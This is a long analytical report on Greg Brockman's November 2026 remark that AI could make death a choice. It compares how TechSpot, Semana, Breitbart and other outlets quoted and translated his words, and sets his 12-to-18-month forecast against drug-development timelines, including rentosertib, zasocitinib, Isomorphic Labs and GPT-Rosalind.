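# Greg Brockman's remark that AI could make death a choice (November 2026)

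## What Brockman said at WSJ Tech

On 4 November 2026, Greg Brockman, the co-founder and president of OpenAI, spoke at WSJ Tech, a *Wall Street Journal* event. He forecast that AI would bring real progress on curing diseases within 12 to 18 months. He also said that "death becoming a choice" was possible. News sites in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Polish put the remark about death in their headlines.

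The evidence for his exact words is weak. The fullest English wording is in TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026), which went online on the morning of 5 November. The date of the talk, Wednesday 4 November, comes from Jornal 24 Horas' *IA poderá 'tornar a morte uma escolha', prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026), a Brazilian site's copy of an article that credits TechSpot. Neither article names the interviewer or the city. TechSpot's page also includes a 5 November post from Fireside Alpha, an account on X, with a clip of the talk. The same post appears in *Brockman, presidente de OpenAI, sorprendió con declaración inesperada sobre la IA* (2026), from the Colombian news magazine Semana. These reports probably all go back to one clip, so their agreement on a phrase does little to confirm it.

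### The speaker

Brockman's background is in software, though he was interested in chemistry first, as he told the technology newsletter Stratechery in September (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, 2026). He grew up in North Dakota, competed in mathematics and chemistry at school, and wrote about 100 pages of a chemistry textbook in the year after school. A friend warned him that no publisher would take a textbook from someone without a doctorate, so he learned to program to put it on a website. He went to Harvard, moved to MIT, and dropped out in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, where he became chief technology officer. He left in 2015 and helped found OpenAI.

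His job there has changed more than once. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, described him as the company's "builder-in-chief", responsible for building the data centres that chief executive Sam Altman planned. In April 2026 he took charge of product as well. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?*, attributed the move to the medical leave of Fidji Simo, who had run OpenAI's commercial products and operations. In August, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* (2026), Brockman telephoned the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, to tell her that her time at the company was ending. By November he had a large say in what OpenAI builds and sells, and an obvious interest in people expecting a lot from the company.

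He has also worked on biology. In *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, announced Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of more than 100,000 species. Brockman "spent part of a sabbatical" working on how the model could quickly process up to a million nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) at once. The resulting design, StripedHyena 2, let the team train Evo 2 on 30 times as much data as its predecessor and allowed the model to process eight times as many nucleotides at a time.

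That is a real contribution to computing, and it shows that his interest in biology predates the talk. But making a network read longer sequences teaches a person little about how long a treatment takes to reach patients, which is what he was forecasting in November.

Shontell (2026), in *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup ever*, dated the sabbatical to "late last year", meaning late 2025, which is most likely a year too late. Arc had scheduled its paper on Evo 2 for 19 February 2025, so the work on the model must have come before that. Stratechery's interviewer placed the sabbatical not long after November 2023, when Altman briefly lost his post.

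### Terms for judging the remark

Curing diseases and making death optional require different measurements. Progress against a disease shows up in clinical trials, usually one medicine at a time. Before regulators approve a new medicine, its developer tests it on people in three phases: phase 1 for safety, phase 2 for first signs of benefit, and phase 3 for proof in large groups. Progress against death itself would have to show up in figures for whole populations. The mortality rate is the share of people of a given age who die within a year. If 10 out of every 1,000 people aged 60 die before they turn 61, the rate at 60 is 1 per cent. Ageing is the bodily decline that makes this rate rise with each year of adult life. Life expectancy combines the rates at all ages into the average number of years people would live if death rates stayed as they are in a given year. Lifespan is how long an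 individual lives. A country that saves more of its infants raises its life expectancy even if the lifespans of its old people stay the same.

### The near-term claim

Brockman first conceded that cures for disease have "become also a trope in this field". He then predicted "real delivery and real significant strides and impacts" on biology, health and the curing of diseases "over the next 12 months, 18 months". Counting from the day he spoke, the deadline for this near-term claim is between November 2027 and May 2028.

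Brockman deserves some credit for acknowledging to his audience that people in AI have promised cures for years. The acknowledgment also holds him to a higher standard, because he said that this time there would be visible results soon.

It is much less clear what would count as fulfilling the forecast. In the words TechSpot quoted, Brockman named no disease, drug or number of patients. "Delivery" suggests that sick people will receive something. "Strides" is broader and might include a good result in mice or a promising phase 2 trial. "Impacts on biology" is broader still, since it would include a laboratory tool that speeds up research. Medicine also makes some strides in any 18-month period, with or without AI, so an advance would count in Brockman's favour only if it were larger than usual and AI were a good part of the reason for it. He supplied no test for either condition. An outsider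 in May 2028 could therefore call the forecast right or wrong on the same facts, depending on which of his terms they applied.

Brockman expects strides in the "curing of diseases." A cure for one illness would fulfil that prediction, and perhaps something less would too. He did not say that AI would cure all diseases by 2028, although Telepolis.pl's *Już za momencik będziemy nieśmiertelni, czyli prezes OpenAI odleciał* (2026) reported that he did.

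The only hint of why Brockman said 12 to 18 months is in the Brazilian article, from Jornal 24 Horas. It reports that right after the forecast, he said several AI models were working on this, "solving these unsolved problems" (translated back from Portuguese), and that results might come out soon. This fits what he had been talking about all autumn. OpenAI had set 10,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. They settled it by finding a counterexample. *Greg Brockman*, a page in the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI, lists several conversations in which he discussed this result. In one, with the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, he moved from the nearly 400 mathematical problems that OpenAI's agents had solved to what the technology might do for other sciences,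 including biology.

If that is the reasoning, it has a gap. A proof is finished once it passes its checks, which a computer can run in hours or days. A medicine proposed by a model still has to go through all three phases of human trials, and their speed is limited by how quickly patients' bodies respond. Successes in mathematics are good evidence that the models can find things people have missed, but weak evidence about how soon cures could arrive.

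### The death claim

In TechSpot's short transcription of the other passage, Brockman said, "I think that we all suffer," and went on to "the question of even just thinking about death becoming a choice". He closed with "All of this is possible." In this report, "the death claim" means the claim that it is possible for death to become a choice.

Brockman's quoted words about death give no year or method and don't mention AI, though the setting makes it obvious that he meant AI. He was also less definite about death than about disease, saying "you're gonna see" progress on disease but only that making death a choice was possible. Spider's Web's *Prezes ChatGPT mówi o długowieczności. "Śmierć stanie się wyborem"* (2026) lost that difference in its headline, where death "will become" a choice. Jornal 24 Horas was more cautious, reporting that Brockman explained this part would still take some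 time. He may well have said so, but the article doesn't quote him on it, and the caution could be the writer's own.

Brockman said AI could make death a choice but gave no date, so he can't be shown to be wrong by any particular year. That also means the claim tells a listener very little, since it could be true whether people stop dying of old age in 2045 or never do.

The order of the two passages affects how Brockman's words about death read. TechSpot printed the forecast about disease first and the words about death after it. In that order, "all of this" seems to refer to everything before it, and death becomes the last item on a list that began with an 18-month deadline. The Fireside Alpha post points to a different order. It opens with Brockman saying that "you look at something like biology", and that this is "not something that's unique to just humans". The text of the post then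 breaks off at "I think that we all", which is where TechSpot's quotation about suffering and death begins. The Brazilian article joins the pieces in the same way and puts the whole passage before the forecast. The "also" in Brockman's line about cures being a trope fits this order too, because he seems to be moving on from one much-repeated promise to the next.

So he probably talked about biology, suffering and death first, said that "all of this" was possible, and only then turned to cures and gave his timeline of 12 to 18 months. A clip can mislead about the order, so a full recording could overturn this. In either order, the 12 to 18 months applies to the strides on disease, but in the likelier order, "all of this" does not refer to them.

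Brockman's phrase "the question of even just thinking about death becoming a choice" has no main verb, and the sentence around it looks like a false start, which is common in speech. Journalists translating the remark had to decide what it meant, and they interpreted it differently.

The most natural reading is that Brockman thinks death itself could become a choice. Fireside Alpha and TechSpot both understood him this way. This reading fits the wording because "death becoming a choice" is a coherent phrase, and his mention of suffering just before it makes sense if he was about to speak of relief from suffering.

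Semana translates the remark differently, quoting him in Spanish as saying that merely thinking about death becomes a choice. The English grammar allows this reading, in which people would no longer have to live with the thought of dying, presumably because medicine had delayed death so long that it no longer troubled them. This is a gentler idea, but an odd one to present as a breakthrough, since many people already avoid thinking about death.

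The Brazilian version makes a still more modest claim, that it is possible to think of death as a choice. Brockman would then be remarking on how far things have come, since a company president can now raise on stage a question that used to belong to science fiction. This reading accounts for the words "even just thinking about", which the bolder reading largely leaves out.

Most likely, Brockman was talking about death becoming a choice, and he softened the claim with "even just thinking about" because he knew how extravagant it sounded. "All of this is possible" then probably refers to death becoming a choice, since it would be a strange thing to say about merely having a thought. This is a judgement about how people talk, and the transcript does not prove it.

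Whichever reading is right, these excerpts don't show what question Brockman was answering or what he meant by "not unique to just humans". He may have meant that animals also fall ill and die, in which case "we all suffer" includes them. Or he may have meant that humans are no longer the only ones studying biology, now that machines do some of the work. He also did not explain "choice". It could mean that nobody dies without deciding to, which would require ending deaths from car crashes and murder as well as cancer. It could also mean only that nobody has to die of ageing or disease, which is already an enormous ambition.

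### What he had said about health before

Brockman had talked about health before. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview dated 1 July, Kantrowitz (2026) spoke with him in front of an audience at the Big Technology AI Summit. According to the episode's description on VoiceRank, the interview explains why he is "most excited about AI's potential in health". Around the launch of OpenAI's Astra model in September, he discussed how ChatGPT could transform healthcare with the technology show TBPN.

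He gave his fullest account to Stratechery in September. He called health "so critical to our mission" and complained that OpenAI's work on it got surprisingly little attention. He said that about 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and that the company was also building one product for clinicians and another for hospitals. With patients, doctors and hospitals all on its systems, he said, OpenAI might be able to help drug developers find enough suitable people for clinical trials, which is a persistent problem. Patients would get into trials they would otherwise never have heard of, and drugs would be developed faster.

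The plan Brockman laid out in September was mostly about information: answering questions, supporting doctors, and matching patients to trials. That is far from making death a choice, but it is more concrete than what he said in November, because he named a bottleneck and a way to ease it. He said nothing to Stratechery about death or about curing diseases by a certain date, and the published descriptions of his other 2026 interviews don't mention either. Based on these sources, he was already enthusiastic about AI's uses in health before November, but had not yet given a deadline or talked about death.

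The length of the deadline was less new. In the same archive, Brockman predicts a "renaissance of entrepreneurship" over the next year or two. He seems to place much of what he expects from AI one to two years away, and in the quoted words he doesn't tie the 12 to 18 months to a particular medicine or trial. In July he had told Shontell that OpenAI was "not there yet" with the value it hoped to deliver, and that most of it was still to come.

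When Stratechery asked Brockman how a company should decide whether to build something now or wait until AI can do it, he said that AI always takes "a little bit longer than you expect", and that when it arrives it is powerful in ways nobody imagined. He was talking about software for computer chips, where a new version can go into use the day it works.

Both claims reflect an idea he has held since he first learned to program. He told the same interviewer that he had been struck by Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed building a machine that learns, because nobody could write down all the rules for it. Brockman said that a programmer can only solve problems he already understands, and that there are many problems no person understands. A learning machine might understand them. To someone who thinks this way, disease and death are also problems that nobody has understood yet, so it is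 easy to call them solvable. Doing so assumes that the main obstacle is a lack of understanding.

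## How TechSpot, Semana and Breitbart reported the remark

Most people who read about Brockman's remark got it third-hand. He spoke on a Wednesday, and by Thursday morning a clip was on X and TechSpot had reported the remark. Semana followed on the evening of 6 November, Colombian time, and Breitbart, a conservative American news site, on 7 November. Breitbart credits TechSpot, while Semana refers to a "nota original" (an original report) that it doesn't name. All three embed or link the same clip.

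### The Fireside Alpha post

The clip came from the X account Fireside Alpha, which four days earlier had posted the Elon Musk clip that TechSpot also used. *E se a morte passasse a ser uma escolha?* (Neto, 2026), an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, reproduces the full text of the Brockman post, which consists of a one-sentence summary and three quotations. The first quotation is the passage about biology, suffering and death, and the second is the forecast about disease.

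TechSpot left out the third quotation, which is a caution. "I think it's gonna take time to really deliver on the full impacts," Brockman said, "just by the nature of this field." He then called it "all possible and doable", mentioned "these models that are solving these unsolved problems", and added, "Clearly, we need to apply it to biology and life sciences."

The full post mentions death before disease, which was already the more likely order. Its caution about timing matters more, because it changes the near-term claim. Brockman promised "real delivery" within 12 to 18 months, but soon afterwards said that delivering in full would take longer. He was therefore forecasting partial delivery in that period, which is more sensible than the forecast in the headlines. It is also harder to get wrong, since he didn't say how much would be delivered by then.

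In his last sentence, Brockman said that the models had solved hard problems in other fields and that OpenAI now needed to apply them to biology. Jornal 24 Horas reported that several models were already working on the matter. This considerably overstated the progress he described, because a company that still needs to apply its models to biology has most of the work ahead of it.

The Brazilian writer took the caution about death from the post but moved it. In the post, it comes straight after the forecast about disease and concerns "the full impacts", a phrase that certainly covers medicine and may well cover death.

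### TechSpot's article

Rob Thubron wrote the TechSpot piece, which carried the label "WTF?!" and a headline ending "But don't hold your breath". The headline is fair to Brockman on death. Fireside Alpha had summarised Brockman as calling it "possible" for death to become a choice, and the headline's "could" is about as strong.

Thubron overstated Brockman's remark about disease. Brockman's "strides" and "impacts" became "major medical breakthroughs" in the headline and the "huge medical advancements we're still waiting for" in the text. The article opens by complaining that the world is still waiting for AI to cure cancer. A reader who puts those two sentences together is likely to conclude that Brockman promised a cure for cancer by May 2028, though the quotations don't mention cancer.

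Thubron also wrote that Brockman was confident AI "will one day cure all that ails us", but he kept that separate from the 18-month deadline. The same day, the Polish site Telepolis.pl mistakenly applied the deadline to a cure for all diseases. A hurried writer could have made this mistake by combining the two claims in TechSpot's article, or from the clip alone.

Thubron, writing in TechSpot, is openly sceptical and gives two reasons. One is that the president of OpenAI is always going to praise AI. This is true, and a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast is correct.

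Thubron's other ground is that people have promised huge breakthroughs "in the next 12 to 18 months" ever since ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so an 18-month promise made then would have fallen due in mid-2024, and a second one made in mid-2024 would have fallen due around the end of 2025. Two missed deadlines would be a good reason to doubt a third, but Thubron doesn't name anyone who made such a promise. He does list other people in technology with high hopes for AI and medicine, and the only date among them is Peter Diamandis's 2030. The complaint is probably right about the general mood since 2022, but it needs examples to show that a particular deadline keeps slipping.

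Thubron also suggests, half-jokingly, that promises like Brockman's might distract people who are complaining about data centres, whose new name, "compute campuses", he mocks. He offers no evidence that Brockman intended this.

### Who relied on whom

Semana's unnamed "original" report was most likely TechSpot's article or something copied from it. The first quotation in Fireside Alpha's post begins with a sentence about biology. TechSpot and Semana both omit that sentence and start at "I think that we all suffer". Unlike the post, they also put the forecast about disease before the words about death. Someone working from the post alone would have had to make the same two changes independently of TechSpot.

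Breitbart's credit shows that it drew on Thubron's article, and its contents support this. Both articles mention Brockman alongside the same four technology figures, in the same order: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Diamandis, Bryan Johnson and Musk. Dozens of people in the industry have said hopeful things about AI and disease, so two writers choosing separately would be unlikely to arrive at the same list.

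The Portuguese article also draws on TechSpot. Neto's links to X posts about Diamandis's and Musk's views contain tracking tags from TechSpot's pages, and her warning that a president of OpenAI will tend to present AI as a route to living forever closely follows Thubron's. But she also went back to the post and printed all of it. The Brazilian writer must have gone back to the post or the clip too, because Jornal 24 Horas has the sentence about biology and the caution about time, and TechSpot's text has neither. Both writers who checked the source behind TechSpot included the caution, while neither Semana nor Breitbart gives it alongside the forecast.

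| | TechSpot | Semana | Breitbart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 November | 6 November, Colombian time | 7 November |
| Headline on death | AI "could" make death a choice | "Death could be a choice", in quotation marks | "will" |
| Verb in the text | "could even become" | "becomes", said of thinking about death | "might eventually" |
| Quotations | Disease first, then death; no caution about time | The same two passages in the same order, in Spanish | Credits TechSpot; no caution about time |
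| Context added | Four technology figures, the age of such promises, data centres | A plain explanation of how AI handles medical data | The same four figures in the same order, the age of such promises |
| Attitude | Mocking | Surprised, otherwise neutral | TechSpot's complaint appears within Brockman's argument |

Thubron cited Sankar as proof that Brockman "isn't alone" in his faith in AI medicine, but Sankar was describing other people's faith, which he called a "mass psychosis". Spider's Web's retelling says Sankar suggests that researchers are convinced AI can find a cure for cancer, and leaves out the "mass psychosis" remark. Neto's retelling kept the remark and presented Sankar as an opposing voice, which is closer to what he meant.

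### Semana's translation

Semana's headline quotes Brockman as saying "La muerte podría ser una elección" ("Death could be a choice"). He never said that sentence in any language, so it shouldn't be in quotation marks, but it is quite a good summary of what he probably meant.

The translation in the body of the article is a problem because it makes merely thinking about death a choice ("el mero hecho de pensar en la muerte se convierte en una elección"), which differs from the headline's claim. People could choose whether to think about dying and still die as before.

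This could have happened because Brockman's phrase has no main verb and a Spanish sentence needs one. The only candidate was "becoming", so the translator, whether a person or a program, made it the main verb. Its subject in the Spanish is the thinking, though in the English it is most naturally death. The translation omits "the question of", which no longer fit the sentence.

A translation that kept the likelier sense would read something like "la cuestión de siquiera pensar en que la muerte se convierta en una elección" (the question of even thinking about death becoming a choice), which is as clumsy and unfinished as what Brockman said. Semana's sentence is smooth and complete, so a Spanish reader cannot tell from it that the original was muddled.

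Semana's opening paragraph gives a third version, in which Brockman suggests that AI could change medicine in the short term and, later, "the way humanity relates to death". That phrase could describe either of the other two claims. Semana may have been trying to make sense of the translated quotation, since a person who can choose whether to think about death does relate to it differently. To its credit, Semana puts disease first and death later, and doesn't extend the 18-month timeframe to death.

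Semana also made smaller additions. It says Brockman gave an assurance that "this time" there would be visible differences, which is firmer than his "I think". It also says he was referring to programs that analyse huge volumes of medical and biological information faster than teams of scientists could. That explanation is reasonable for a general reader, but it is Semana's own. Brockman's post doesn't describe how the models would help, except to say that they solve unsolved problems.

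### "Will" in the headline, "might" in the text

Breitbart's headline uses "will" where TechSpot's uses "could", but Breitbart's article uses the weaker "might eventually". The article's wording reflects Brockman's remarks more accurately. He had said that it was possible for AI to make death a choice and that the full impacts would take time, so "eventually" is fair, even though Breitbart doesn't report his caution about timing.

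The headline presents a possibility Brockman raised as a prediction. People who saw only the headline, as many do on social media, came away thinking he had predicted it.

The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber had done the same before Breitbart. Its article *OpenAI başkanından yapay zeka açıklaması* used "will be an option" in the headline, but in the summary death "could" become a choice. On 6 November, the Polish site Spider's Web used "will" in both the headline and the text, each time in quotation marks. Polish and Turkish can both express "could", so translation doesn't explain the change. More likely, several editors separately decided that "will" made a better headline.

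Breitbart made a less visible and probably worse error with TechSpot's complaint. Thubron had written, in his own voice, that promises of this kind date from ChatGPT's launch. Breitbart included this point in its account of Brockman's argument, so a critic's objection reads something like Brockman's own admission. Brockman had admitted that cures were a "trope" in his field, and a writer in a hurry could easily blend the two ideas. But admitting to a cliché is much less than admitting that the industry has promised the same thing, on the same timetable, for four years.

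Spider's Web made the same complaint more concretely and presented it as the writer's own opinion. It acknowledged that doctors use AI as an aid and that life sciences researchers have a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-Rosalind. But it said the average person notices none of this and instead sees an internet full of machine-made content and electronics made more expensive by data centres buying up memory chips. This is a better argument than TechSpot's because it doesn't depend on anyone having missed a deadline. It is fair to ask someone who has promised "delivery" when ordinary patients will notice a difference.

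However, the same article cuts off its quotation of Brockman's forecast at "impact on biology", before he mentions health and curing diseases. The article covers both in its own words, but a good laboratory tool could fulfil the promise as quoted.

### Other coverage that week

The *Wall Street Journal*, which hosted the event, seems to have found something else more newsworthy. Neto links to a *Journal* article about Brockman that, judging by its URL, covers OpenAI's rough first half of the year and the takeoff in coding that followed. If that was the *Journal*'s main story from the interview, the remark about death was an aside that became the headline only after Fireside Alpha excerpted it and put it at the top of a post.

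On 5 November in China, 凤凰网, the news site of the broadcaster Phoenix, published *布罗克曼称AI可帮患者匹配医学研究，但新药上市仍须临床试验* (2026). It reports much more sober comments that Brockman made on the podcast *No Priors*. He said that treatments already exist for some diseases, but the research is scattered across so many papers that patients and doctors can't find it in time. An AI that recognised a patient's condition and found the matching studies could bring existing treatments to more people, and he thought this could make a practical difference in the short term. According to the article's summary, he also stressed that new drugs still have to pass safety assessments and clinical trials.

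Brockman was not replying to the coverage of WSJ Tech, and he doesn't seem to have mentioned death. But his comments suggest a plausible meaning for "real delivery" within 12 to 18 months. Finding an existing treatment could happen in that time because it doesn't require taking a new drug through three phases of trials. Nothing in the Fireside Alpha post shows that he had this in mind on stage, and "curing of diseases" would overstate what a literature search does. Still, he said this at about the same time, and it fits the deadline much better than the breakthroughs in TechSpot's headline.

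Even 凤凰网 made a bigger claim in its headline than in the title it gave the page for search engines. The headline above the article calls AI a new variable in humanity's conquest of disease, while the search title is about matching patients to research and the continuing need for trials.

No correction from any of these outlets and no reply from OpenAI has come to light. The silence is hard to interpret, since OpenAI would have had little to gain by saying publicly that its president had only called immortality possible.

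## What medicine can deliver in 12 to 18 months

OpenAI estimates in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to go from target discovery to approval in the United States, about ten times as long as the period Brockman named. At that pace, no drug that researchers start on now will be on sale by May 2028. Unless AI can remove most of those years, the near-term claim depends on drugs that are already far along in development, or on help for patients that doesn't involve a new drug.

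### How a drug reaches patients

A target is something in the body, usually a protein, that helps cause a disease. Researchers choose a target and look for a molecule that changes its behaviour without harming anything else. They test the best candidate in animals for toxicity and work out how to manufacture it. The drug then goes through three phases of human trials. Finally, a regulator reviews the results. In the United States, this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

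| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass | What AI can speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | Most projects fail | Most of the work |
| Animal tests and manufacturing | 1 to 2 years | Varies widely | Predicting which molecules are poisonous |
| Phase 1 | 1 to 2 years | About 50% | Very little |
| Phase 2 | 2 to 3 years | About 30% | Finding suitable patients |
| Phase 3 | 2 to 4 years | About 60% | Finding suitable patients |
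| Approval | 6 to 12 months | About 90% | Paperwork |

These are rough historical averages and vary a good deal between diseases. The last four pass rates multiply to about 8 per cent (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9). OpenAI uses the rounder figure of one approval for every ten drugs entering trials.

So far AI has saved the most time in the first row. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, reported that it takes 12 to 18 months on average to find a candidate for formal safety testing, and that its chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules along the way. The traditional time is two and a half to four years. Brockman gave the same 12 to 18 months, but a drug that reaches this stage in that time has not yet been tested in people.

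Human trials are much harder to shorten, because most of the time goes into finding patients and then waiting to see what happens to them. AI can help hospitals find patients for a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, but the trial still has to run until the patients on placebo have measurably declined, which often takes a year and a half.

Reducing failures in drug development may matter more than speeding it up. OpenAI argues that gains in early discovery "compound downstream", because a better choice of target leads to better experiments later. If AI improved the choice of targets enough to raise the share of drugs that pass phase 2 from 30 to 60 per cent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each would take as long as before.

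Some early evidence comes from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which the blogger Dubach draws on. They found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent passed phase 2, which is close to normal, though the sample was small. Phase 1 mainly tests for safety and phase 2 for benefit, so AI seems to have been better at finding safe molecules than effective ones. Dubach calls this problem the "Phase II wall".

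### A molecule designed the day after the talk

Suppose an AI model designs a promising molecule on 5 November 2026, the day after Brockman spoke. Where is it in May 2028?

The drug is most likely still in the laboratory. Chemists make the first version, find that it dissolves badly or sticks to the wrong protein, and design another. At Insilico's average pace, the team would choose a final candidate between November 2027 and May 2028, and formal safety tests in animals would be just beginning.

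Suppose, very generously, that the first design was perfect. The team still has to manufacture the drug to a standard fit for people, give it to animals for weeks and examine their organs afterwards. A fast company might do all this in about a year. The FDA then has 30 days to object to the proposed trial. The first volunteer could take the drug early in 2028. By May, phase 1 would be under way, probably in a few dozen healthy people, and for most diseases no patient would have taken the drug yet.

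Some new medicines have reached patients within 18 months. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, and the FDA authorised it that December. But researchers had already worked on the technology for years, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and tens of thousands of people volunteered. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials quickly collected enough infections to show a difference between vaccine and placebo. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had made for his mutation in about six months. He was one patient with a life-threatening disease, so the FDA could allow the treatment without the usual trials. Neither case offers a way to speed up the testing of a drug for Alzheimer's or heart failure.

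A drug already in phase 3 has much better prospects. The FDA usually takes about a year from submission to decide on a new drug, or about eight months if it gives the drug priority. For a decision by May 2028, a company would normally have to apply by September 2027. If each patient's treatment lasts a year, the last patient had to join the trial by about the summer of 2026. So most of the new drugs the FDA approves before Brockman's deadline were already in late trials, or past them, when he made the forecast, and any AI used to design them was several years old by then.

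A new use for an approved drug can move faster, since doctors already know a lot about its safety. A team could go almost straight to phase 2 and, in a disease that responds within weeks, have a result by May 2028. American doctors can also prescribe an approved drug for a disease that isn't on its label, so some patients could benefit at once. Without a trial, though, they risk taking a drug that does nothing for them.

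A diagnostic tool is even quicker to deliver, because software doesn't need a year of animal tests and a hospital can often find out within weeks whether a diagnosis was right. Regulators review some medical software, but a diagnostic tool is still the easiest way for a good model to reach patients within 12 to 18 months.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico, has the best claim of any drug to have been discovered by AI. Insilico used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until patients can't breathe properly. Half of them die within about two to four years of diagnosis.

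Its phase 2a trial, a small, early form of phase 2, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China for 12 weeks. Insilico's researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group. Patients with this disease typically lose lung capacity, so any rise is encouraging.

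But each group had only about 18 people. The trade publication GEN reported that taking 30 mg once or twice a day brought no meaningful improvement, even though two 30 mg doses add up to the same 60 mg that did so well as a single dose. The drug may have to reach a high peak in the blood to work. The 60 mg group's result may also have been partly luck, which is a good reason to run a bigger trial.

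In July 2026 Insilico announced that trial, a phase 3 study of 320 patients who will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Under the company's timetable, the last patient will join by November 2028, the first results will arrive by December 2029, and approval could come by September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work needed to reach a drug candidate, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

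Insilico identified TNIK as a target at the end of 2019. Even if everything goes to plan, rentosertib, one of the field's great successes, will have taken almost 11 years to get from target to approval. That is still within OpenAI's range of 10 to 15 years.

Insilico expects to spend 26 months recruiting patients and 12 months treating each one, if the first patient is due in September 2026. Proffitt gave that date as September 2025, presumably a slip, since Insilico announced the trial in July 2026. With about 50 hospitals taking part, each would enrol roughly one patient every four months.

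This makes Brockman's September idea of using ChatGPT to match patients to trials look good. If Insilico could fill its trial in 6 months instead of 26, it would have results around April 2028, just inside his deadline. Approval would still come too late, around January 2029, but shortening the trial by 20 months would save about as much time as Insilico gains from all its AI at the design stage. Finding patients with a rare lung disease is less exciting than designing molecules, but it may be where OpenAI could help soonest.

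### Zasocitinib and Isomorphic Labs

The FDA could approve zasocitinib much sooner. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the FDA is giving the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, four months after Brockman spoke.

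The evidence for zasocitinib is strong. Its owner, the Japanese company Takeda, compared it with a placebo and an older pill, Otezla, in two phase 3 trials with more than 1,800 adults, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*. Another phase 3 trial compared it with deucravacitinib, which blocks the same protein, TYK2. Stein Gold (2026), who led that trial, reported in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that after 16 weeks, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib. She attributed the difference to how precisely zasocitinib targets TYK2 and how long it keeps blocking a particular immune signal.

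Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug depends on the definition. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule with software that combined physics simulations with machine learning, but researchers already knew about the target. Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion at the end of 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, so the language models Brockman was talking about had nothing to do with its discovery. The drug doesn't cure psoriasis, which is a chronic disease, and patients take the pill every day. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, it will be good news for people with psoriasis and a credit to computational chemistry, but it will provide almost no evidence about Brockman's forecast.

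Isomorphic Labs is a better guide to what recent AI can do, because it has had nearly every advantage. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, founded it within Google's parent company in 2021. Its software estimates how tightly possible drugs will bind to their targets, so chemists can choose which ones are worth making, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds.

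Isomorphic Labs has not yet announced a human trial. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was preparing for its first. Sixteen months later, when it announced $5 billion of new funding, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described positive results in preclinical work (laboratory and animal tests) that were "setting the stage for clinical entry". This pace is defensible, because choosing a candidate carefully costs far less than a failed trial. But sixteen months is about as long as Brockman's whole forecast, and at the end of that time one of the best-funded companies in the field was still preparing for trials.

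### GPT-Rosalind and the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's main tool for biology is GPT-Rosalind, a language model released in April 2026. Scientists use it to search papers and databases, analyse data, form hypotheses and plan experiments. A free add-on connects OpenAI's models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. OpenAI says the model should speed up "the early stages of discovery", which fairly describes what it does.

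The model's most impressive result came from a test on unpublished data, which can't have been in its training data. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, asked it to predict what sequences of RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from genes, would do, and to write new sequences. OpenAI compared its scores with 57 earlier ones from human experts. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for writing, but a scientist with a real problem may not know which of ten answers is best.

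The other scores are more modest. On LABBench2, a test of research skills such as finding papers and designing protocols, GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares a newer version with GPT-5.5. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5 per cent against 25.1 on medicinal chemistry, and 21.6 against 20.4 on long problems in genomics. The gap was larger in a test of troubleshooting real laboratory work, at 63.2 against 55.8.

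OpenAI wrote the chemistry and genomics tests to be hard, so the model can score low and still be useful. But it gets about a quarter of the marks in medicinal chemistry, and a chemist still has to catch its mistakes. Since the specialised version is barely ahead of the general one in these two fields, future gains will probably come mostly from better general models.

OpenAI limits the model to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper safety oversight and restrict access to approved staff, because a model that can help with biology research could also help someone make a weapon. At first only American business customers qualified. The model came out of preview in September 2026 and is now available to eligible organisations worldwide. Users include the drug companies Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk. They may well discover drugs with it, but those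 drugs will then face the same delays as rentosertib.

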